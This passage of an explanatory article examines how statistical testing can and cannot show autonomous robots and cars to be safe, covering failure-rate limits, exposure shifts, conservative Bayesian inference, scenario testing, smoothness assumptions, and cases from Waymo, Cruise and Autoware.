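or one in 20,000. The hazard function behind this average has a sharp jump, from zero on ordinary routes to 0.5 on the route past the edge.

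The robot completes one trip safely with probability 1 − r. If the trips are independent, it completes N in a row with probability

(1 − r)^N.

Suppose a robot falls half the times it passes the edge, but passes it so rarely that its chance of completing any one trip without a fall is 0.99995. Its chance of completing a 10,000-trip test without a fall is then 0.99995^10,000, or 61%.

To turn a perfect record into a limit with 95% confidence, engineers set (1 − r)^N = 0.05 and solve for r:

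r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

where the 3 comes from −ln(0.05), as it did in the test distances of ISO 21448. After 10,000 trips without a fall, the limit is 0.0003, or one fall in about 3,300 trips. The robot's true rate is a sixth of that, so the limit is correct.

The 95% means that if r were above 0.0003, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a fall. It is not the probability that this robot is below the limit. That probability would also depend on what the engineers knew about the robot beforehand.

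None of this depends on the shape of h(x). Suppose a second robot has a loose wheel that tips it over with probability 0.00005 on every trip, whatever the route, so its hazard function is flat. Over 10,000 independent trips, both robots have the same probability of any given number of falls. The limit is therefore equally valid for both, and the count can't be used to tell which one is being tested.

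*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure probability of an automated car as the average of a hazard function, weighted by exposure. The formula holds even though this function takes only the values 0 and 1 and so has to jump wherever it changes.

### How many miles?

The best-known use of this law is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour,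 would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That was the easiest version of the task. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. If their death rate were actually 20% lower than that of human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer.

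Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the first calculation gives only 3.9 million miles for them, or two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show in advance that the cars were safe enough with respect to deaths and injuries, and that developers would also need other methods. Their argument depends on the harm being rare, so it would be just as strong if every hazard on the road varied smoothly.

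### What the average leaves out

A test of 10,000 trips includes one pass of the dock edge on average, and has a 37% chance of including none. The limit of 0.0003 is still valid, but it barely restricts what can happen at the edge.

If a condition occurs on a share s of all trips, its failure probability cannot exceed 0.0003/s without pushing the average over the limit of 0.0003. For a condition on 1% of trips, the cap is 3%. For a condition on one trip in 10,000, the formula gives 3, so the system could fail every time the condition occurs without this by itself breaking the limit. A standard could set separate limits for particular conditions, but this would require more testing.

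The gap matters most when exposure changes. Suppose the warehouse manager rearranges the shelves, and one trip in 100 now takes the robot past the edge. The fall rate becomes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one fall in 200 trips. This is about 17 times the limit that the test supported, even though the robot has not changed. The test was valid, but it measured an average over the earlier mix of trips.

Software engineers have long known about this effect. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people running the same program can have different probabilities of failure, because one often enters inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does.

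Engineers can apply a limit from a test to new conditions without assuming smoothness if they know how exposure has changed. If no condition becomes more than K times as common as it was in the test, the average failure rate cannot rise more than K-fold, because no condition's contribution to the average grows by more than that. In the warehouse, passes of the edge become 100 times as common, so the limit rises from 0.0003 to 0.03. The true rate of 0.005 is below this new limit, but the limit is weak. The method fails if the new layout includes a condition that could not occur under the old one.

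A finer approach models the conditions separately. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into eight states, based on whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. It uses recordings of human driving to estimate how often a car moves from one state to another. An engineer could substitute figures for another city and recalculate the accident rate. However, this only works if the risk within each state stays the same, and a state as broad as "fast, at an intersection, braking" could contain an abrupt change in risk like the one at the dock edge.

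The simplest remedy is to test again. At a rate of 0.005 falls per trip, 600 trips under the new layout have a 95% chance of including at least one fall. Testing detects large increases in risk quickly, but here it does so only when a robot falls over the edge, so the yard below should be empty.

Predicting future failures from past ones also requires the software to stay the same. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) note in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that the IEC 61508 guidance on estimating failure probabilities from past use applies only to exactly the same software. Under a strict reading, retraining a robot's neural network resets its count of safe trips to zero.

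### When trips are not independent

The formula (1 − r)^N also assumes that the conditions on each trip are drawn independently. Real trips tend to share conditions. An aisle can stay blocked all afternoon, and fog can affect every car in a city at once.

Suppose the robot makes 100 trips a day. On one day in 1,000, a large delivery blocks the main aisle, and 10 of that day's trips go past the edge. The long-run average is still one trip in 10,000 past the edge. But a test of 10,000 trips lasts 100 days and has a 90% chance of including no such day. The robot's chance of a perfect record rises from 61% to about 90%, although it is no safer. For this hazard, the test is a sample of 100 days, so a perfect record supports only the claim that fewer than 3% of days include a fall.

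*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) measures how much this assumption can matter. It compares a model with independent results to one in which each result can depend on the one before. In both models, confidence at first rises as the record of safe operation grows. But if there is any doubt about independence, the most cautious estimate of confidence then falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is reliable, or that it has been in one long stretch of easy conditions.

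### Using what engineers already know

Counting failures ignores what engineers knew before the test. They might have good reason to trust a machine, for example because a simple emergency brake, which they have verified separately, backs up its neural network. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so engineers have to make up some of the details, and these can heavily affect the result when a test produces few or no failures.

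Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate meets our engineering goal". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method bases its answer on the one that gives the least support for the safety claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to automated cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

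Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the confidence that the system meets it, and p the failure rate that the assessor wants to claim as a limit. After n miles without a failure, the worst case places probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. Among the rates that meet the goal, ε makes a perfect record least likely. Among the rates that break the claim, one just above p makes it most likely. The resulting confidence in the claim is

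θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

The table applies the formula to two cases. For the car, the claim is that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. For the dock robot, the claim is at most 0.0003 falls per trip, and the goal is 0.00005.

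| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Trips without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 20,600 |
| 50% | 273 million | 11,800 |
| 90% | 69 million | 3,000 |
| Counting alone, with no prior belief | 275 million | 10,000 |

Compared with counting alone, strong prior evidence cuts the required distance to a quarter, while weak evidence increases it. No amount of safe driving justifies claiming a failure rate below ε, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates. Failures during the test also increase the required distance. If the cars cause 43 deaths, the method needs about 79 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, to support a claim that Kalra and Paddock's approach would support after 5 billion.

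Like simple counting, this calculation uses only the average failure rate, so it doesn't require the hazard function to be smooth. But it assumes that the rate stays constant and that failures on different miles are independent.

Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a change of exposure. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, and the company wants to move it to City B. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car, all the evidence carries over and the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million miles in City B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than it drove in City A. The car needs these extra miles because the assessor's strong belief that it met its goal applied to City A, and the assessor has only a weaker belief that City B is no more dangerous.

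In the warehouse example, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on that judgement. Suppose the robot has completed 10,000 trips under the old layout without a fall, and the assessor began with 90% confidence that it met its goal. An assessor who is 95% sure that the new layout is no worse must ask for about 2,800 more trips. At the true new rate of 0.005 falls per trip, those trips would produce about 14 falls and reveal the mistake. The calculation is otherwise conservative, but it takes the assessor's beliefs as given, so an assessor who is 99% sure needs no new trips and would approve a robot that falls 17 times as often as the limit allows.

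### When the log omits the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026) give a different warning about low-fidelity data, by which they mainly mean records that count failures without describing them. Their example is a monitor in an automated car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement, and a coarse log might record both as "failure".

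The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it can matter a great deal after even one. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many further correct decisions the monitor must make before an assessor can regain 95% confidence. In one case, with about 900 billion correct decisions before the failure, an analysis that distinguishes the two types requires about 10 trillion more, while one that lumps them together requires roughly a thousandth of that.

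Under weaker assumptions, no amount of further evidence is enough. The assessor may be unable to rule out that a good monitor might never allow a dangerous movement, and that its rare failures might all consist of intervening when it doesn't need to. In that case, a single dangerous movement that gets through is strong evidence that the monitor being tested is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred cannot draw that conclusion, and so ends up too optimistic despite using a method designed for caution.

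This result does not solve the problem of tests that differ from real use. Salako and Muhammad restrict it to the periods between significant software updates or changes of environment, and they refer to models like the one for City A and City B to describe the effect of such a change. The practical lesson for the dock robot is to record where each fault happened and whether it was a needless stop or a wheel over the edge.

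### Choosing scenarios or driving miles

Engineers can use scenario testing to seek out dangerous conditions that are rare in ordinary use. They divide the operating conditions into kinds of situation, such as "a pedestrian crosses at night", and run a number of tests of each. In mileage testing, situations turn up as often as they do in real life. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues compares the two methods and finds that neither is always better.

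Mileage testing and scenario testing can be compared by the failure rate that remains after engineers have tested a system and fixed what they found. In the simplest model, the system has one fault, which causes a failure in a randomly chosen situation with probability q. A mileage test of t such situations misses the fault with probability (1 − q)^t, so the expected failure rate afterwards is q(1 − q)^t. The chance that scenario testing misses the fault depends on how many tests go to the kind of situation that contains it.

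If the warehouse engineers can run 10,000 tests, they might define 20 kinds of trip and test each 500 times. If one kind is "passes the dock edge", they will almost certainly see a fall within the first ten tests of that kind. A mileage test of the same size would miss this failure 61% of the time.

Now suppose the fault is a raised floor joint in the main aisle, which tips the robot over once in 1,000 crossings, and that 60% of trips use this aisle. A mileage test includes about 6,000 crossings and misses the fault only once in 400 attempts. The scenario test includes 500 trips down the aisle and misses the fault 61% of the time. When engineers divide their tests equally among n kinds of situation, and both methods are equally good at finding the fault within a kind, scenario testing is more likely to find it if the faulty kind makes up less than 1/n of real use, which is 5% here.

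The model assumes that engineers repair a fault completely without creating new ones, and that somebody thought of the right scenario. If nobody lists the dock edge, scenario testing may never reach it, but a long enough mileage test eventually will.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao cites a study of large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent an average of one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

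Scenario tests can still provide an average failure rate if engineers weight each kind of situation by its share of real use. Hazards don't need to vary smoothly for this to work if the tests of each kind are a random sample from real use, or if engineers test risky cases more often and correct for doing so, which is called importance sampling. If they instead choose one typical test to represent each kind, they are assuming that similar conditions carry similar risks.

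Average failure rates from simulators can also mislead. In an illustrative example, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near misses in 500 road situations with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, and judge the two rates too uncertain to count as a match. They warn that even matching rates may come from quite different failures. A small real-world sample will usually contain no examples of a very rare failure. If a sample from a warehouse includes no falls from the dock edge, a simulation that leaves out the edge will match it exactly, because both show zero falls.

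### Waymo's average and its closed lanes

Waymo's record shows both the strength and the limits of an average. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The distance is close to the 275 million miles that seemed out of reach for a test fleet in 2016. Injury crashes are common enough that this many miles can give a meaningful average.

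On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that there were no collisions. It paused freeway rides across the country and later recalled its robotaxis (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

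The two sets of facts are compatible because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, however dangerous the manoeuvre was. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. If it had expanded freeway driving to the others, its cars would have met more freeway closures, and an average from the earlier mix of roads could have understated the risk. A type of crash that never occurred in the 270 million miles on record could still happen once every 90 million miles.

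The DMV's findings describe what the cars did, which is not enough to show whether they failed suddenly in the sense used here. The cars could have become steadily more likely to enter a closure as the cones were further apart or the light was worse, or their behaviour could have changed abruptly at some threshold. The findings do show a weakness in an uncommon condition, and its recurrence suggests a problem broader than one unlucky combination of sensor readings.

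### Cruise's second movement

The Cruise crash is a closer fit. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath. According to the California DMV, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, the car moved about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour.

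In a recall report filed with NHTSA that November, covering 950 cars, Cruise identified the cause as its collision detection software, which had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact the car would try to clear the lane, but in this crash it should have stayed where it was. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay still in such cases.

The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one. Ordinary driving hardly tests what a car does after hitting a person, because that so rarely happens. Someone who thought to run a track test with a dummy lying in front of the car might have found the problem in an afternoon.

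This kind of mechanism can produce a sudden failure because one classification determined whether the car stayed still or drove off. A slightly different point of contact or sensor reading might have led to the other action. But the official findings cover a single crash and do not give the probability of a wrong classification for slightly different impacts. Random variation in the sensor readings could have made that probability change gradually, even though the car's response was all or nothing.

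## Does a passed test show that nearby conditions are safe?

A passed test shows that nearby conditions are safe only if there is a limit on how fast the system's safety margin can change between them. Counting failures over representative trips does not require such a limit. But engineers usually choose the conditions for track tests and simulations, and use those few to represent all the others. This reasoning is valid if the limit holds, but the tests themselves cannot establish it.

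### The covering argument

Let m(x) be the margin in condition x, positive when the system is safe and zero or less when it fails. Suppose the margin has Lipschitz constant L, and a test in condition x₀ gives a margin of m₀. In any other condition x, the margin can be lower by at most L times the distance, so

m(x) ≥ m₀ − L · ‖x − x₀‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖x − x₀‖ is less than m₀/L. One passed test therefore shows that every condition within a distance m₀/L of x₀ is safe, including untested conditions.

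Suppose a robot heading straight for the edge of a loading dock starts braking 60 cm before it and slows at 1 m/s². At v metres per second, it needs v²/2 metres to stop. In a test at 0.8 m/s, it stops after 32 cm, leaving a margin of 28 cm. For speeds up to 1 m/s, each extra centimetre per second reduces the margin by at most 1 cm, so L is 1. The 28 cm margin is therefore enough to show that every speed from 0.52 m/s to 1 m/s is safe. At 1 m/s, the guaranteed margin is 8 cm and the true margin is 10 cm.

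Engineers need to know the size of the margin to calculate how far a test result extends. If the test record shows only that the robot stopped in time, the margin may have been 28 cm or 1 mm. The margin must also be repeatable. If dust on the floor changes the grip from run to run and nobody measures the dust, the 28 cm describes a single run, and engineers have to subtract an allowance for the variation before they divide by L.

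Engineers could apply the same reasoning to the hazard function h(x), but it gives much weaker results. If a system passes a thousand tests at one sensor reading, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure probability at that reading is at most 0.3%. At the dock, where the risk can change by 20 percentage points per centimetre, the risk one centimetre closer to the edge could still be as high as 20.3%.

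### How many tests would cover everything?

To show that the full range of operating conditions is safe, engineers need enough tests for the regions they clear to cover that range without gaps. Suppose five inputs matter, such as speed, load, floor friction, light and approach angle, and engineers rescale each to run from 0 to 1. If each test clears all conditions within 0.05 of the tested value in every input, it covers a tenth of each input's range. Ten tests then cover one input, 100 cover two, and 10⁵ = 100,000 cover all five. At ten minutes per test, 100,000 tests would occupy a test track day and night for nearly two years.

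These neighbourhoods are boxes. If L instead limits change per unit of straight-line distance, the neighbourhoods are balls. Each ball fills less than two millionths of the space, so engineers need at least 600,000 of them to cover it. If L is twice as large, the radius halves and the number of boxes rises 32-fold, to 3.2 million. With the original L, adding a sixth input multiplies the number of boxes by ten.

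In easy conditions, the system passes by a large margin, so each test clears a large neighbourhood and engineers can space the tests widely. Near the limit of what the system can do, the margin approaches zero and the neighbourhoods shrink with it, which usually leaves a strip of conditions that no test clears. The strip is harmless if the approved operating conditions exclude it.

If the margin jumps, no L exists, and the argument can't show that any nearby condition is safe. However many tests the system passes, a failure can lie between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, n tests leave at least one gap of width 1/(n + 1) or more, and a narrower band of failures can fit inside it. A thousand tests spread over a metre can therefore miss a band almost a millimetre wide. If engineers choose the thousand conditions at random, a perfect record limits the total share of failing conditions to about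 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but it doesn't show that any particular untested condition is safe.

Engineers can also do without smoothness if they know that a single edge separates all the safe conditions from all the unsafe ones. Each test can then halve the interval that contains the edge, so ten tests narrow a metre to about a millimetre. A loading dock has one such edge, but a neural network may have learned many thresholds in unknown places.

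### Mcity's neighbourhoods

The neighbourhood assumption is explicit in Mcity's competency test, published in October 2026. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare it to a driving licence test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. A few numbers define each test case for a competency. For responding to a car that cuts in, these are the distance and difference in speed between the two cars when the other car starts to move across.

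Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case will, with high probability, pass any case in a neighbourhood around it. Harder cases get smaller neighbourhoods. The radius is

γ(c) = 1/δ(c),

where c is the test case and δ(c) is its risk.

The risk usually depends on how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the risk levels mainly from recordings of human drivers. A cut-in is trivial if it requires less than 0.27 m/s² of braking, low-risk up to 1.96, medium-risk up to 4.41 and high-risk up to 7.06. Above 7.06 it is infeasible, because tyres on a dry road cannot slow a car any faster. Every case within a level has the same risk value. The engineers test only the low, medium and high levels, and place their tests closer together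 as the risk rises.

After n passed cases, the confidence that the vehicle has the competency is

Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ p(c) q(c) dc,

where the integral runs over all the conditions that the neighbourhoods cover. Here p(c) is the remaining probability of failure in case c. It falls as the vehicle passes more cases nearby, and it is higher for riskier cases. The weight q(c) is proportional to the radius γ(c). Engineers choose the smallest number of cases that brings the confidence above their target.

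The radius 1/δ depends on the difficulty of the case, which engineers calculate beforehand, while the covering argument's radius m/L depends on the margin m from the vehicle's performance in the test. Under 1/δ, a car that stops with four metres to spare therefore gets the same neighbourhood as one that stops with four centimetres to spare in the same test. Liu and colleagues measure margins, but use them to grade how cautiously the vehicle drives.

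The weighting also favours easy cases. Suppose half of the covered conditions have a risk of 1 and a 1% remaining chance of failure, and the other half have a risk of 4 and a 10% chance. The plain average is 5.5%, which gives a confidence of 94.5%. Weighting by q(c) gives the harder half a quarter of the easier half's weight, which lowers the average to 2.8% and raises the confidence to 97.2%. The vehicle then meets a 95% target that it would otherwise miss.

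The formula also needs a value for the chance of a hidden failure near a passed test. In their cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of no hidden failure to 1, which makes p(c) zero. The formula then gives 100% confidence across the covered conditions after a single pass. More tests enlarge the covered region but cannot raise the confidence. If Part II relies on the same setting, its 95% confidence level does not account for possible failures between passed cases. The 95% level presumably describes how much of the region the tests cover.

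### Where Autoware failed

Liu and colleagues tried the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They simulated 783 cases across 14 competencies and ran each case three times. One collision in any run was enough to fail a competency, and Autoware passed six of the 14. The simulator gave it the exact positions of other road users, so the results cover its decisions but not errors in sensing.

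If failures cluster in one part of the test space, a moderately dense set of tests will probably find them. A single failure surrounded by passes is much easier to miss. The table shows the pattern of failures for each failed competency, mostly by time to collision at the start of the run.

| Failed competency | Cases | Runs with a collision | Where the collisions were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Nearly everywhere, except where the car got past first or started far away |
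| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Mixed with passes at similar times |
| Another car turning left across the path | 99 | 55.6% | One group below 0.3 s, another from 1.85 to 3.86 s |
| Another car joining the roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | Spread from about 1 to 7 s |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% | One band from 0.99 to 1.92 s, with passes on both sides |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | One group from 1.22 to 1.43 s, with all passes above 1.9 s |
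| Another car turning right into the path | 72 | 2.8% | One group from 1.14 to 1.25 s |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | One group from 0.40 to 1.11 s, among near misses |

The two turning tests with collision rates below 3% are the most informative, because a smaller set of tests could easily have missed their failures. When Autoware turned left across oncoming traffic, seven of 273 runs ended in a collision. These runs came from five cases, all starting with at most 1.11 seconds to collision. In another 19 runs, all starting with at most 1.64 seconds to collision, the two cars passed over the same patch of road less than 1.5 seconds apart. In every run that started with more than 1.64 seconds to collision, that gap was at least 4.2 seconds. Autoware braked from the start in all seven collisions, but too gently.

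These failures are clustered together and surrounded by near misses. An engineer who used measured margins to set the neighbourhoods would have found very small margins in this region and tested it more densely.

None of the five cases produced a collision in all three of its runs. If a case has a one in three chance of a collision on each run, all three runs will pass about 30% of the time. So a pass may not even show that the tested condition is safe.

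In the other test, a car turned right into Autoware's path. Six of 216 runs ended in a collision, all starting between 1.14 and 1.25 seconds. These collisions also cluster, but Autoware's behaviour within the cluster changed abruptly. It did not brake at all in the six collisions, and it braked in every other run. One case had a collision in a run that started at 1.25 seconds, but in its other two runs, which started between 1.26 and 1.28 seconds, Autoware braked and avoided the other car.

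A threshold in time to collision would explain the first case but not the next one, in which Autoware braked in a run that started at 1.21 seconds. In the first case, it had failed to brake with slightly more time, 1.25 seconds. Something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the exact speeds or the timing of a calculation. The car could have avoided all six collisions with braking that is possible on a dry road.

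There are too few runs to tell whether the probability of braking jumps or climbs very steeply. Either way, the whole group spans only 0.11 seconds, so tests spaced 0.2 seconds apart could have missed it.

### Easy cases that failed

The neighbourhood method treats a wider range of nearby conditions as safe around an easy case than around a hard one. The test with a car turning left across Autoware's path shows how this can go wrong. Each case gave the same result in all three runs, with 55 cases ending in a collision and 44 passing. The collisions in runs that started with a time to collision below 0.3 seconds are unsurprising, because the other car turned when Autoware was almost upon it. But 102 runs that started with 1.85 to 3.86 seconds also ended in a collision, while others with as little as 1.03 seconds passed.

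The difference was whether Autoware was already slowing when the other car began to turn. If it was not, it braked a median of 2.3 seconds later or never braked. Of the 96 low-risk runs, 39 ended in a collision. Low-risk cases get the largest neighbourhoods, so a pass in one could be taken as evidence that others are safe when they always fail.

Time to collision combines distance and speed into one number, so two cases with the same value can have very different distances and speeds. The overlap between passes and collisions suggests that neighbouring cases had opposite outcomes, but does not prove it.

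The test with another car joining the roundabout has a clearer example. In all six runs of two low-risk cases, Autoware entered the shared stretch first, then braked almost to a standstill, and the other car hit it from behind. In two other cases, which also started with more than 5.5 seconds to collision, Autoware either drove on ahead or gave way, and nobody crashed. The collisions happened when Autoware combined these two safe responses.

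A system can also pass the tests for a competency even though its behaviour changes abruptly between similar conditions. In tests with a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane, Autoware never hit the vehicle. When it stopped, it left at least 3.8 metres between them, but in a third of the runs it drove past, once with 24 cm to spare. Whether it stopped depended mainly on how far the vehicle stood to one side, and each case gave the same result all three times. Similarly, Autoware stopped at a yellow light when it was at least 1.93 seconds from the line and drove on when it was at most 1.64 seconds away. The switch happened somewhere between those two times, a range that was not tested.

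Failures can also depend on narrower conditions. In a separate crash-rate test, Mcity researchers found that Autoware could get stuck in a roundabout, but only when another car was in one position relative to it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

Even when a vehicle passes every case, the conclusion that it is safe in nearby conditions depends heavily on the neighbourhood assumption. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases. If those had been a random sample of cut-ins, the passes alone would give 95% confidence that the failure rate was at most 8%. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software on a real track, using five cases for each of two competencies, and it passed all ten. With five random cases per competency, the same calculation gives a limit of 45% for each. They present the track tests as a demonstration that the method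 is feasible.

### Smoothness inside a cell

Zhao and colleagues make a different assumption in their reliability model, which adds up a classifier's failures over small cells of the input space. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the model and applies it to underwater and ground robots.

Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a small enough region have the same correct label. The size of the region depends on r-separation, which means that examples of different classes are at least a certain distance apart. Engineers then estimate the proportion of inputs in the region that the network gets wrong. Dong and colleagues argue that this proportion is more useful than knowing only whether any error exists, because every practical application tolerates some risk.

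The estimate therefore remains valid even if the network's answer changes abruptly inside a cell, as long as the correct answer is the same throughout the cell. This assumption is reasonable for photographs, since slightly changing a few pixels does not turn a pedestrian into a lamp post. It fails for a cell that straddles the edge of a loading dock, where the correct action changes from "drive" to "stop" within a centimetre. Engineers can avoid this problem by putting a cell border at the edge if they know where it is.

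The estimate also depends on how engineers sample within a cell. If a network handles 1,000 random inputs from a cell correctly, at most about 0.3% of the cell is faulty, with 95% confidence. But the same limit applies to the probability of failure in real use only if real inputs are spread over the cell in the same way as the samples. A robot that follows a painted line may pass through the same thin slice of a cell thousands of times, and the fault could lie in that slice.

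With each added input, the number of cells also grows as fast as the number of tests needed to cover the input space. With 250 divisions per input, as in the worked example of Zhao and colleagues, two inputs give 62,500 cells and five give almost a trillion. Nearly all of those would contain no test data.

### When the declared limit is wrong

Engineers who test a finite set of scenarios often assume that quantities such as a car's path change smoothly between scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues report that this assumption does not hold in general. They cite a 2023 paper by Mori, Storms and Peters about which moving objects a car must perceive to follow a safe path, and a 2020 survey by Neurohr and colleagues that found no method for assuring smoothness. A counterexample refutes the assumption as a general rule but does not show how often it fails in practice, and methods may have appeared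 since the survey. Autoware's results show one way the assumption can fail, because a car that stops behind an obstacle takes a very different path from one that drives around it.

Engineers can state a Lipschitz limit and check it against their data, but the check can only disprove the limit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, study a robot that follows a fixed sequence of commands. A simulator predicts its path, and a few measurements of the real robot show the simulator's error at those points. Their method, ForeReach, also needs a declared limit on how fast that error can change. It uses the limit to calculate a tube that should contain the robot's real path, and certifies the plan if the tube stays clear of obstacles.

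ForeReach first compares every pair of measurements. If the error changes between two points by more than the declared limit and the assumed noise level allow, at least one of the two is wrong. Even if no pair breaks the limit, the limit may still be wrong elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues deliberately declared a limit that was about 32 times too low, and it still passed the check against the measurements. In data without noise, the tube was too narrow, and ForeReach issued a false certificate even though the robot's real path led into the obstacle. With noise, the limit passed again, but the allowance for noise widened the tube until it touched the obstacle, so ForeReach issued no certificate. When the researchers halved the declared limit again, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

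A mistake this large can go unnoticed. Suppose the measurements are 10 cm apart and the declared limit lets the error change by 1 mm per centimetre, which would allow an error of only 5 mm halfway between them. If the error actually changes 32 times as fast, it could rise to 16 cm at the halfway point and fall back before the second measurement, so the two measurements would still match.

Huang and colleagues also prove that if a plan passes through a region without measurements, two smooth systems can fit all the data and still differ there by any amount. Without an assumption about that region, no method can therefore contain every possible path in a tube of finite width. The assumption could come from physical laws with known parameter ranges, or from a mathematical bound on a learned model. The slopes between measured points cannot justify it, because the system may change more steeply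 somewhere between those points.

More data can make an error bound less reliable if the data come from the wrong place. Huang and colleagues compared ForeReach with a simpler method that fits a single error bound to all the measurements, using a simulated vehicle with plans that led away from the measured region. With 25 measurements, the simpler method's tubes contained 42% of the real paths. With 400 measurements, all from the original region, this fell to 4.5%, because the tubes had narrowed without any new evidence about where the vehicle was going.

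With a valid limit, the covering approach worked well. Every tube that ForeReach completed for those plans contained the real path, and it did not certify any plan for which it could not complete a tube. With 400 measurements, it certified 98% of the safe plans within the well-measured region. For plans from a learned controller, moving the same number of measurements to the areas the controller used raised the share of safe plans certified from 70% to 97%.

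### How small can a large error be?

Engineers often judge a simulator or a risk model by its average error. A small average rules out a large error somewhere only if the error changes smoothly enough between nearby conditions.

Let e(x) be the difference between a model's predicted failure probability and the true one in condition x. If the prediction and the truth have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, the error cannot change faster than K = L₁ + L₂. If the error reaches E at one point, it is at least E − K · r at distance r from that point, so it is at least E/2 everywhere within E/(2K).

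With d inputs and box-shaped neighbourhoods that fit inside the range, this region has a volume of

(E/K)^d.

A large error in a smooth model must cover a region of at least some minimum volume, so random tests have a reasonable chance of finding it.

Suppose K is 2 on scales from 0 to 1, and a model predicts a 10% risk in a condition where the true risk is 60%, so E is 0.5. With one input, the error is at least 25 percentage points across a quarter of the range. Eleven random tests have a 95% chance of including a condition in that quarter. With five inputs, the minimum volume is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1% of the space, and engineers need about 3,070 random tests for the same 95% chance.

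The average error gives a similar warning. With one input, the error forms a triangle at least E high and 2E/K wide, so the average across the range is at least E²/K, or 12.5 percentage points. With five inputs, the corresponding minimum is

E(2E/K)⁵/6,

or 0.26 percentage points. A model with five inputs can therefore look very accurate on average and still be wrong by 50 points in one place, even though it is smooth.

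At a jump there is no K, and the minimum volume is zero. Suppose a robot knows its exact position in a 10-metre aisle, but its map puts the dock edge 1 cm too far out. The map is right for 999 of the 1,000 centimetres. In the remaining one, it predicts that the robot is safe, but the robot falls. The map's average error is 0.1%, and a thousand random tests along the aisle have a 37% chance of missing that centimetre. If the map were out by 1 mm, its average error would be a tenth as large, but it would still predict that the robot was safe in a millimetre where it would fall.

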